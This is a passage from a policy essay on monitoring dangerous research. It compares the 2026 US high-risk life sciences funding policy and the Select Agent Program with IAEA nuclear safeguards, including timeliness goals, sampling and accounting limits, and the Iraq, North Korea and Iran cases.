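The policy works through conditions on federal money. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. The government has set up a working group to look into privately funded work. For now, an institution that receives federal life sciences funding must identify and report dangerous gain-of-function research even when a private donor pays for it, but the policy doesn't forbid the research. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal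 money later.

The threat of losing federal funding works best on university scientists whose careers depend on federal grants. The government can only take away money it provides, so a company that has no federal funding and wants none has nothing to lose, much like a judgment-proof company facing a lawsuit.

Purely computational research is another gap. Researchers can design a new biological agent on a computer, or build software that does so, without breaching the policy, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a federally funded proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects.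 There is a reasonable case for applying the rules only when someone plans to make the agent, because a computer file can't infect anyone and most computational biology is harmless. However, a finished design can reach people whom the funding rules do not bind.

The policy also depends on an independent review body and detailed guidance that may not exist yet. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body and until 17 November to issue the guidance. They seem to have announced neither by early December, although they may have acted without publicity. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another, and the longer period would run until 16 January 2027. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires a review panel only at institutions whose federally funded research might be dangerous, while another requires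 one at every institution with federal life sciences funding.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects must wait until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, the government has no working procedure for telling banned projects from suspended ones.

### A system with the force of law

A separate American system, the Federal Select Agent Program, applies to research regardless of how it is funded. It took its present form under a law Congress passed in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program and keep a list of agents and toxins, such as the SARS virus, that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health.

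Anyone in the United States who wants to hold a listed agent must register first, regardless of who funds the work. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, which must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Some experiments need separate approval, including certain attempts to make a listed agent resistant to drugs. A person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

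| | July 2026 policy | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Conditions on federal funding | Statute |
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Anyone holding a listed agent |
| What brings work under the rules | The likely result of the experiment | The agent's place on the list |
| Main checks beforehand | Attestation and review | Registration and background checks |
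| Main penalties | Loss of funding, with a ban of up to five years | Fines and prison |

The criminal penalty solves part of the problem with private laboratories, because staff fear prison even when their company has no grants to lose. It also lets the state act on a precursor breach. Prosecutors can charge someone for holding an unregistered vial before anything has escaped, without having to prove that an experiment would have gone wrong.

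A list is easy to apply, but it covers only the dangers that officials have already thought of. The health department did not add viruses that combine the COVID-19 virus with the factors that make the original SARS virus dangerous until November 2021, when scientists had been working on the new virus for almost two years. An engineered pathogen may also have no name to put on a list until somebody makes it. The 2026 policy avoids this problem because it applies to experiments according to their expected results. But it is much less clear than a list, because scientists can disagree in good faith about what an experiment might produce, but not about whether a freezer contains a listed virus.

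The United States uses lists and definitions together, since the new policy leaves the Select Agent Program's powers intact. But a private laboratory that makes an unlisted virus more transmissible may not be covered by either.

### Do the rules stop the wrong research?

Scientists had complained about vague wording since the executive order of May 2025. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told the journal Science that the order was too broad and could restrict low-risk studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

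Lipsitch thinks agencies could implement the 2026 policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical and believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. If she is right, the amount of research lost will be hard to measure, because nobody records the experiments that scientists decide not to propose.

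The policy's definition of potentially dangerous research gives some grounds for complaint. Research counts if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", and does not count if the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either, so two careful experts could disagree about whether a one-in-a-hundred chance counts. The policy also describes some research as unacceptable in any circumstances, but a footnote says that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to new medicines against its potential harm.

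Tuberculosis research shows how this can go wrong. A scientist studying how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug may grow resistant strains in the laboratory, which is the third outcome on the list. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics doubt that these projects could cause the kind of disaster the policy aims to prevent. Officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen, 虎嗅网 reported. If the critics are right, many of the suspensions were false alarms. The suspensions have lasted almost a year and a half, during which tuberculosis has killed more than a million people a year. The suspended projects might not have saved many of them, but the harm from pausing useful medical research can't be undone.

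ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, defends the policy as an improvement. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the earlier rules as complex and subjective and the new policy as a single, clear standard. It adds that the policy does not aim to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Once the review body exists, it can in principle examine the tuberculosis projects and recommend that the harmless ones resume. The claim that the standard is clear is harder to accept while the agencies' guidance is still pending.

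Supporters of tighter rules have a stronger argument that does not depend on this policy's wording. When the 2024 policy came out, a group of experts said the existing restrictions were not enough to ensure safety and security, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the value of the research, which scientists disagree about.

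Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the country should reduce the danger by investing in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Other experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions on gain-of-function research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026).

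Segal's proposal lowers the chance of an accident in each experiment, while a ban lowers the number of experiments. Either can reduce the total risk of an accident, but safe facilities don't help if the danger lies in the published results. A laboratory could have made the ferret virus without an accident, and someone else could still have copied the published method.

### How much do the dangerous experiments achieve?

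An official applying the approval rule needs to know the benefit of an experiment and the chance of disaster. GAO looked for evidence of both in scientific articles, official reports and interviews with eight experts.

Seven of the eight agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who believed it had helped said the research let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cells to test whether a vaccine worked. One who disagreed argued that medicines respond to diseases found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear outside it.

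The disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. Some sources count any study that adds to the knowledge from which a vaccine later emerges, while others count only research that leads directly to a product. Almost any good study of a dangerous virus has some value by the first standard, but very few do by the second. GAO did not try to settle which standard is right, and the views of eight experts chosen to represent a range of opinion cannot show what most scientists think.

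None of GAO's written sources identified an outbreak, illness or accident that had definitely resulted from this research. Of the eight experts, one believed that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but said that other explanations were plausible too. The other six named no such event.

Scientists do few of these experiments, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. GAO found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but the dangers its sources described were hypothetical.

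In its audit, GAO found that the health department generally had procedures for assessing risks and could refuse to fund a project whose risks were too great. GAO's main criticism was that the department did not always tell the public what it had assessed or how researchers would reduce the danger. It recommended that the department share more of this information, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The 2026 policy should help by requiring the new review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

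GAO has made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the past decade, and by December 2025 agencies had carried out all but nine. One of the nine was to make a single organisation responsible for assessing the combined risk from all the country's high-containment laboratories. Without such an organisation, each agency can judge its own projects sensibly, but nobody assesses the total risk.

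### Accidents in laboratories that already had rules

Ordinary research on dangerous pathogens has a longer record than gain-of-function work, and that record includes several escapes. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. She fell ill in 1978, after the disease had disappeared from nature. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though nobody has established how it reached her. Government advisers had inspected the laboratory twice and recommended each time that the work continue.

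In 2004, researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS from material that staff wrongly believed they had made harmless. The infection spread to a researcher's mother, who died, and to a nurse who had cared for the researcher. Nine people caught SARS before quarantine ended the outbreak.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. The site had government licences to handle the virus. Investigators thought it had most likely leaked from old drains. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work.

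In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the Select Agent Program, accidentally sent possibly live anthrax bacteria to colleagues in laboratories with weaker protection. They had used a method that did not reliably kill the bacteria. Dozens of people may have been exposed, although none fell ill. This and other incidents at federal laboratories helped prompt the funding pause that autumn.

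Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases, because they include only accidents that somebody noticed and investigated, and the number of experiments that went well is unknown. They do show that a licence and an inspection don't guarantee containment. In Beijing and at the CDC, people thought the material was already safe, so a larger fine for releasing live pathogens would probably not have changed what they did that day, but a required test to confirm that the pathogens were dead might have.

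In all four cases, the damage also stayed limited. Doctors could recognise smallpox and SARS, and health officials could trace and isolate the contacts. A pathogen altered to spread faster, or to evade vaccines or detection, could leave much less time for this. That is the best argument for refusing some experiments instead of relying on containment, even in a laboratory with an excellent safety record.

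Where experiments go ahead, officials need to hear about accidents quickly, because an infected researcher can pass on a virus within a few days. Under its current guidelines for genetically engineered material, NIH (2026) gives institutions 30 days to report significant problems, which is soon enough to learn from broken equipment. It requires immediate notice of possible exposures in the two highest classes of containment laboratory, and of clear exposures in the class below. A draft that NIH published in August 2026 would extend its rules to natural agents that cause human disease.

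## How quick and how thorough must monitoring be?

As with laboratory accidents, how quick monitoring must be depends on how fast the harm can develop. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for half a century and have quantified it.

The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to let the agency check all their nuclear material in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, inspection and surveillance.

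*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the standard agreement between the agency and such a country, which aims for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for weapons or for a purpose the country does not explain. It is a precursor breach, and other governments may still be able to correct it before it leads to the irreversible use of a bomb.

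### How much material, and how soon?

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for material lost during manufacture. Conversion time is the time a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes that the country has already built and tested its secret workshops and made all the non-nuclear parts. Conversion time does not include the time to move the material or assemble the bomb.

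The IAEA's timeliness goals are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, and they determine how often inspectors visit. The figures below come from the agency's 2001 glossary. The agency may allow more time in a country where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
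| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors must notice missing nuclear material sooner if it needs less work before it can go into a bomb. Uranium bombs need uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, around 4 percent of typical power reactor fuel and at least 20 percent of highly enriched uranium. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, but the fuel is so radioactive that separating the plutonium takes special equipment.

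The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that Thomas Cochran worked for, thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. It estimates that a technically advanced country could make a small bomb from one kilogram of plutonium.

### Detection has to leave time to respond

Cochran accepted the agency's estimate that converting metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days. He calculated that the laboratory at Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. But the agency's goal of detecting a diversion within one month puzzled him, because a country that diverted metal just after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the month was up. According to the agency's own 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time.

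In his view, even detection within a week would be too late. The agency's staff would still have to write a report for its governing board, the board would have to report to the UN Security Council, and diplomats would need time to pressure the country.

His objection applies to any monitoring of a danger that could become irreversible. Detection time plus response time must be shorter than the time to irreversible harm. If finished bomb parts are the point of no return, and the country works as fast as the agency thinks possible, the rule leaves this much time for detection:

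| Material | Shortest conversion time | Response takes 5 days | Response takes 30 days | Response takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7 days | 2 days | None | None |
| Used reactor fuel | 30 days | 25 days | None | None |
| Low-enriched uranium | 90 days | 85 days | 60 days | 30 days |

If governments need a month to respond, even a perfect alarm on a store of plutonium metal would go off too late to stop a country from building a bomb. More inspectors would not help. Either governments have to respond faster, or the country has to be further from a bomb when it starts.

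Cochran chose the second option. He wanted to forbid countries without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, except in used fuel, and from running plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium on any useful scale. He proposed this preventive rule because he thought monitoring could not be quick enough. The rule would be hard to negotiate, since the treaty recognises every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and some countries have invested heavily in these plants.

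In its conversion times, the agency assumes that a country has already prepared everything. A less prepared country would take longer, and inspectors might notice the preparations. The one-month goal is also a maximum, so inspectors may detect a diversion sooner. But the most dangerous government is one that has planned a diversion carefully, and it can choose when to carry it out.

A fixed inspection timetable makes it easy for a country to choose when to divert metal. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a country that diverts metal on the second has about four weeks before the next visit. If they come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of a visit within seven days of the diversion is 1 − e^(−7/30), or about 21 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take a visit every three days on average.

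The agency uses surprise inspections at some fuel factories. Operators send daily records to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the records with what is on site, so operators have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them.

### How many items do inspectors have to check?

An inspector who arrives in time may still check the wrong containers. Suppose a store holds N containers, a thief has emptied d of them, and the inspector picks n at random. Each emptied container escapes the check with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspector accepts a chance β of missing them all, setting the two equal gives the formula in the IAEA's glossary:

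n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The number d depends on how the operator has packed the material. If each container holds 1 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants a significant quantity has to empty eight. If each holds 8 kg, one is enough. For a store of 1,000 containers, the formula gives these numbers of checks:

| Containers the thief must empty | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
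|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109 | 206 |
| 8 | 251 | 438 |
| 4 | 438 | 684 |
| 2 | 684 | 900 |
| 1 | 900 | 990 |

With 1 kg containers, checking about a quarter of the store gives a 90 percent chance of detection. If Cochran's organisation is right that one kilogram is enough for a bomb, the same chance of detection requires checking 900 containers in that store.

Spot checks are efficient when a violator has to break the rules many times, because the inspector needs to find only one of the violations. When a single violation is enough to cause the harm, the chance of catching it equals the share of items checked. Even the largest audit that the American pathogen policy permits, a quarter of researchers' statements, has a 75 percent chance of missing a single false statement.

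A regulator can sometimes change d instead of n. Packing dangerous material in smaller amounts, or dividing a dangerous task among several people who would each have to break a rule, creates more chances to catch a violation. This works only for dangers that can be divided, and a single vial of an engineered virus may be enough to start a pandemic.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who picks an emptied container will recognise it. If the instrument detects only 90 percent of them, checking every container still leaves a 10 percent chance of missing a single emptied container. A thief can make detection harder by taking 10 grams from each of 800 containers instead of emptying eight. Two random checks then have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 800, but a quick measurement may not show that a container is short by just 1 percent. Inspectors therefore combine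 many rough measurements, which find empty containers, with a few precise ones, which find small shortages.

### When does the risk of being caught deter a government?

Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a government from trying to build a bomb. In the simplest game, a government either complies and gets nothing, or cheats. If it cheats and succeeds, it gains G. If inspectors detect the diversion in time for others to stop it, the government gets no bomb and suffers a loss L, for example from sanctions or a military strike.

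Suppose a government gains G if it cheats without being detected in time and loses L if it is. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the government is better off complying when p is greater than G/(G + L).

Suppose a government values a secret bomb at 10 and would suffer a loss of 40 if caught. Any chance of timely detection above 20 percent (10/50) should deter it. The random monthly inspections described above, with a 21 percent chance of a visit within seven days, would be just enough if every visit found the diversion and others could respond at once. If responding took three days, inspectors would have to arrive within four days of the diversion. The chance of that is about 12 percent, so the government could expect to gain by cheating.

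| Loss if caught, compared with gain from success | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 9 times as large | More than 10% |
| 4 times as large | More than 20% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| A quarter as large | More than 80% |
| No loss | Certainty |

The condition differs from the one for the factory that dumps waste, because the factory keeps its savings when it pays the fine, while a government caught in time is punished and also doesn't get the bomb. If the government already has the bomb when it is caught, it keeps it, and other countries may hesitate to punish it, so late detection deters much less.

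The bottom row describes the terrorist who accepts any punishment, whom nothing short of certain interception would deter.

Deterring a government from cheating may take a much lower chance of detection than stopping one that cheats anyway. If the chance of detection is 21 percent, a government that cheats will go undetected 79 percent of the time. Whether 21 percent is enough to deter a government depends on how much it values a bomb and fears the consequences, and outsiders can only guess at both. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect. If the harm is irreversible, setting the inspection rate just above an estimated threshold is risky, because a wrong guess about one leader's motives could lead to catastrophe.

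Cutting inspections makes cheating more attractive, but inspectors are tempted to do it after years without a violation, when inspections look like a waste of money. If an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent a breach that does $1 trillion of harm, it is worth doing if the chance of such a breach is above one in a million. Inspectors cannot conclude from a long clean record that the chance is lower than that.

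### Seals and cameras

Measuring the plutonium in 900 containers every few days would be impractical, but seals greatly reduce the work. Inspectors measure the contents once, close the container and attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. On the next visit, they examine the seal instead of measuring the plutonium again.

A seal can be a metal wire or a fibre-optic cable, since it does not have to be strong. The wire or cable is joined to a body with a unique number and markings, so that nobody can replace the seal unnoticed. Some seals contain electronics that record every opening and closing. Unless a seal has a remote connection, inspectors learn that it was broken only when they next visit, so the interval between visits still limits how quickly they can detect tampering.

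Cameras and radiation detectors cover the time between inspections. For example, a detector can count bundles of used fuel as they leave a reactor. If the country agrees, some of this equipment sends encrypted data and reports on its own condition straight to the agency, so staff can learn of a fault or tampering before the next inspection.

None of this equipment can show on its own that someone has diverted material. An operator may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, and a camera may fail. Inspectors then have to measure the material again, which leaves less time to respond.

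Monitoring does not have to be fast if the operator waits for the result before taking a step that is hard to undo. One of the agency's newer systems works this way. Before an operator welds shut a canister of used fuel for long-term storage, the system compares the operator's declarations with data from the agency's own instruments. The operator welds the canister only after receiving notice that the two match. The system depends on the operator's willingness to wait, and could not stop one who welded the canister anyway.

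### Accounting for material that nobody can count

Seals and cameras supplement the agency's main method, which is accounting. The operator adds what has arrived since the last inventory to what was there before, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is there now. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors check the operator's figures with their own measurements.

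The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero in a store of fuel assemblies, which people can count one by one. It is almost never zero in a plant that dissolves fuel or handles powder, because every measurement has some error and some of the material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant and about 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

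At a large plant, a one percent uncertainty amounts to a lot of plutonium. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, give the example of Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 30 kg in the example above would therefore be unremarkable, even though it is enough for more than three bombs.

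Suppose the agency wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, it should raise the alarm when more than about 132 kg is unaccounted for. A theft of 8 kg would then increase the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to only 6 percent. Lowering the alarm level to 8 kg would catch half of such thefts, but it would also raise an alarm in 46 percent of years when nobody had taken anything.

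Kuperman and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to take 246 kg from a plant of this size, about 30 bombs' worth, for the chance of detection to reach 95 percent at the same rate of false alarms. Detecting the loss of 8 kg that reliably would take measurements about 33 times as precise. They also warn that operators may ignore or switch off an alarm that sounds too often, so an overly sensitive alarm can make detection less likely.

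More frequent accounting makes a sudden theft easier to detect. A measurement error of one percent of a week's plutonium at Rokkasho would be about 1.5 kg, so a loss of 8 kg should be detectable. Frequent accounting helps much less against someone who takes 150 grams a week for a year if the instruments err in the same direction each time, because repeating a measurement does not remove that kind of error. Cleaning out and measuring a large plant also takes about a week, so weekly accounting must use instruments that estimate the material inside running equipment. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6 percent.

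A pipe at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing 190 kg of plutonium before the leak was discovered in 2005. The plant was under European safeguards with a one-month goal for detecting missing material, but about eight months passed before accounting staff noticed that the figures did not match. They still noticed before the plant's safety detectors registered the leak. Several of those detectors were not working.

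By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. Most of it had stuck to the inside of the sealed boxes where staff handled it. The instrument for measuring it in place contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

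Neither case was a known theft, and Japan was cooperating with the agency. The cases are evidence that accounting at such plants can be far too slow and imprecise, but not that anyone has used this weakness to make a bomb. The agency also uses seals, cameras and random inspections, which a thief at Rokkasho would have to get past. Kuperman and colleagues reply that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks for cameras and seals to cover them all. They would not allow more such plants until safeguards can meet the goals set for them.

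### Looking for sites that nobody has declared

The monitoring described so far applies only to material and sites that a country has told the agency about. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover the records and certain agreed points at those sites. A government could pass every inspection while running a secret plant somewhere else. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War showed that this was a real danger.

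The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose to accept. Those that do must report much more, including their uranium mines, their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on their nuclear sites, and their manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can then compare these reports with each other and with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

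The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, and can visit other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, but for a building on a site they are already inspecting, two hours is enough, and sometimes less. They can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the samples for tiny particles that may reveal past activity. An operator can move equipment in a day, but may find it much harder to remove every particle.

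The protocol does not let inspectors search wherever they like. They may not check a country's reports "mechanistically or systematically", and they need the board's approval to take samples across a wide area. A country can also arrange a visit to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

A secret enrichment plant can be very hard to find. Cochran cites an estimate by MIT researcher Marvin Miller that a plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might cover only 500 square metres and release almost nothing into the air. Cochran calculates that feeding the plant with diverted ordinary reactor fuel could cut the enrichment work for a bomb by more than 80 percent. Inspectors therefore need to consider secret plants and declared sites together.

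Inspectors cannot use the sampling formula to decide how many places to search for secret plants, because it requires N, the number of items in the store, and nobody has a list of secret plants. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggest that it would set targets for how often staff carry out particular analyses and visits. These targets measure effort, and nobody can convert them into the probability of finding a secret plant if one exists.

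If the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity in a country that has accepted the protocol, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then inspect declared sites less intensively. This frees inspectors for places that worry them more, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the system works. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reported that the agency still had to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness in these countries but no longer included the results in its yearly report.

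Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the agency can be confident enough of finding every secret plant to justify fewer checks at declared ones. They add that a country could send diverted material abroad for processing. If the agency has missed a secret plant, the country can convert material as quickly as the agency's worst case assumes, while inspectors allow themselves more time to detect the diversion.

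## What happened when states broke or left nuclear safeguards?

The IAEA's governing board has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In most cases, the first strong evidence came from a war, a defector, a foreign intelligence service, an exile group or the country's own new government. North Korea is the only one of the six where that evidence came from the inspectors' measurements, and the only one that went on to build a bomb.

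### Iraq: a secret programme beside inspected buildings

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the fuel of Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and always found it there. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on a secret programme to enrich uranium. It did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them. Its main method used giant magnets to separate uranium-235. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few outsiders were looking for it.

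Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Expecting a war, its leaders ordered scientists to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from fuel that was under inspection. Inspectors counted the fuel in November and found nothing missing. Their next visit was months away, so Iraq might have finished the extraction before anyone noticed. American-led bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before the scientists had processed the fuel.

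The rest of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the war, when the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere. A defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. That September, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents about the weapons programme. Inspectors then destroyed the equipment, and by early 1994 they had shipped the last highly enriched uranium out of the country. Iraq admitted its plan for the inspected fuel only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

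This response came in time mainly because other governments went to war over Kuwait, and safeguards contributed little. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors might have kept counting the same fuel while Iraq finished its bomb.

The inspectors had counted correctly, but only what Iraq had declared. The board used its existing powers to correct part of this weakness. In 1992, it confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared places. It also told countries to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Wider reporting and access needed each country's consent, so the board drew up the Additional Protocol.

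### North Korea: early detection and a late response

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors tested this claim with samples from its Yongbyon site. Separation removes americium from plutonium, but more forms as some of the plutonium slowly decays, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation over several years. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

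In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea of hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within weeks, the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994, it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made.

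The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement postponed the special inspection until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced again that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had found the discrepancies. A faster alarm would not have helped, because other governments had years to act and could not agree on anything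 that worked.

### A treaty that its members can leave

North Korea used Article X of the treaty, which lets any member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must explain those events and give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice, usually counted as 90 days. It decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

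An ordinary safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country stays in the treaty. A government can therefore build enrichment plants legally, accumulate material under inspection, and then leave with everything it has learned and built. A company has no similar way to withdraw from environmental law to avoid a fine for dumping waste.

The 90-day notice period for leaving the treaty is meant to give other governments time to respond, but a well-prepared country with unused highly enriched uranium could finish its bomb parts well before the period ended. Inspectors keep their legal rights during the notice period, although North Korea had expelled them before it gave notice. North Korea also claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had served the other 89 days in 1993. The treaty's members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid.

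The withdrawal clause made sense because governments were giving up a powerful weapon while a few others kept theirs, and many would probably have refused to do so permanently when a neighbour might later acquire one. Changing the clause now would need the agreement of all the nuclear-armed members and most of the rest, so governments have tried to make leaving less attractive. In 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. American export agreements also require safeguards to continue after the agreement ends, but these conditions do not cover plants that a country built on its own, as North Korea did at Yongbyon.

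Some Iranian politicians want their country to leave too. In September 2026, a member of parliament proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, and another was still calling withdrawal a national demand in mid-November (*Press TV's NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). A member of the parliament's national security committee told reporters that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because even debating withdrawal could bring further harm. A government that reasoned this way would give notice only after it had a weapon, when the warning would be of little use.

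### Iran from the hidden sites to the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare Natanz because it still followed the old 180-day rule. Inspectors then found that Iran had failed to report imported uranium and experiments with it, which it was already obliged to declare.

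The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Iran kept building centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It had a few hundred when the sanctions began and about 19,000 by 2013. In 2009, Western governments revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

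Sanctions were expensive for Iran, though, and in 2015 it agreed to a deal with six other countries. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, and accepted much closer monitoring, including of uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

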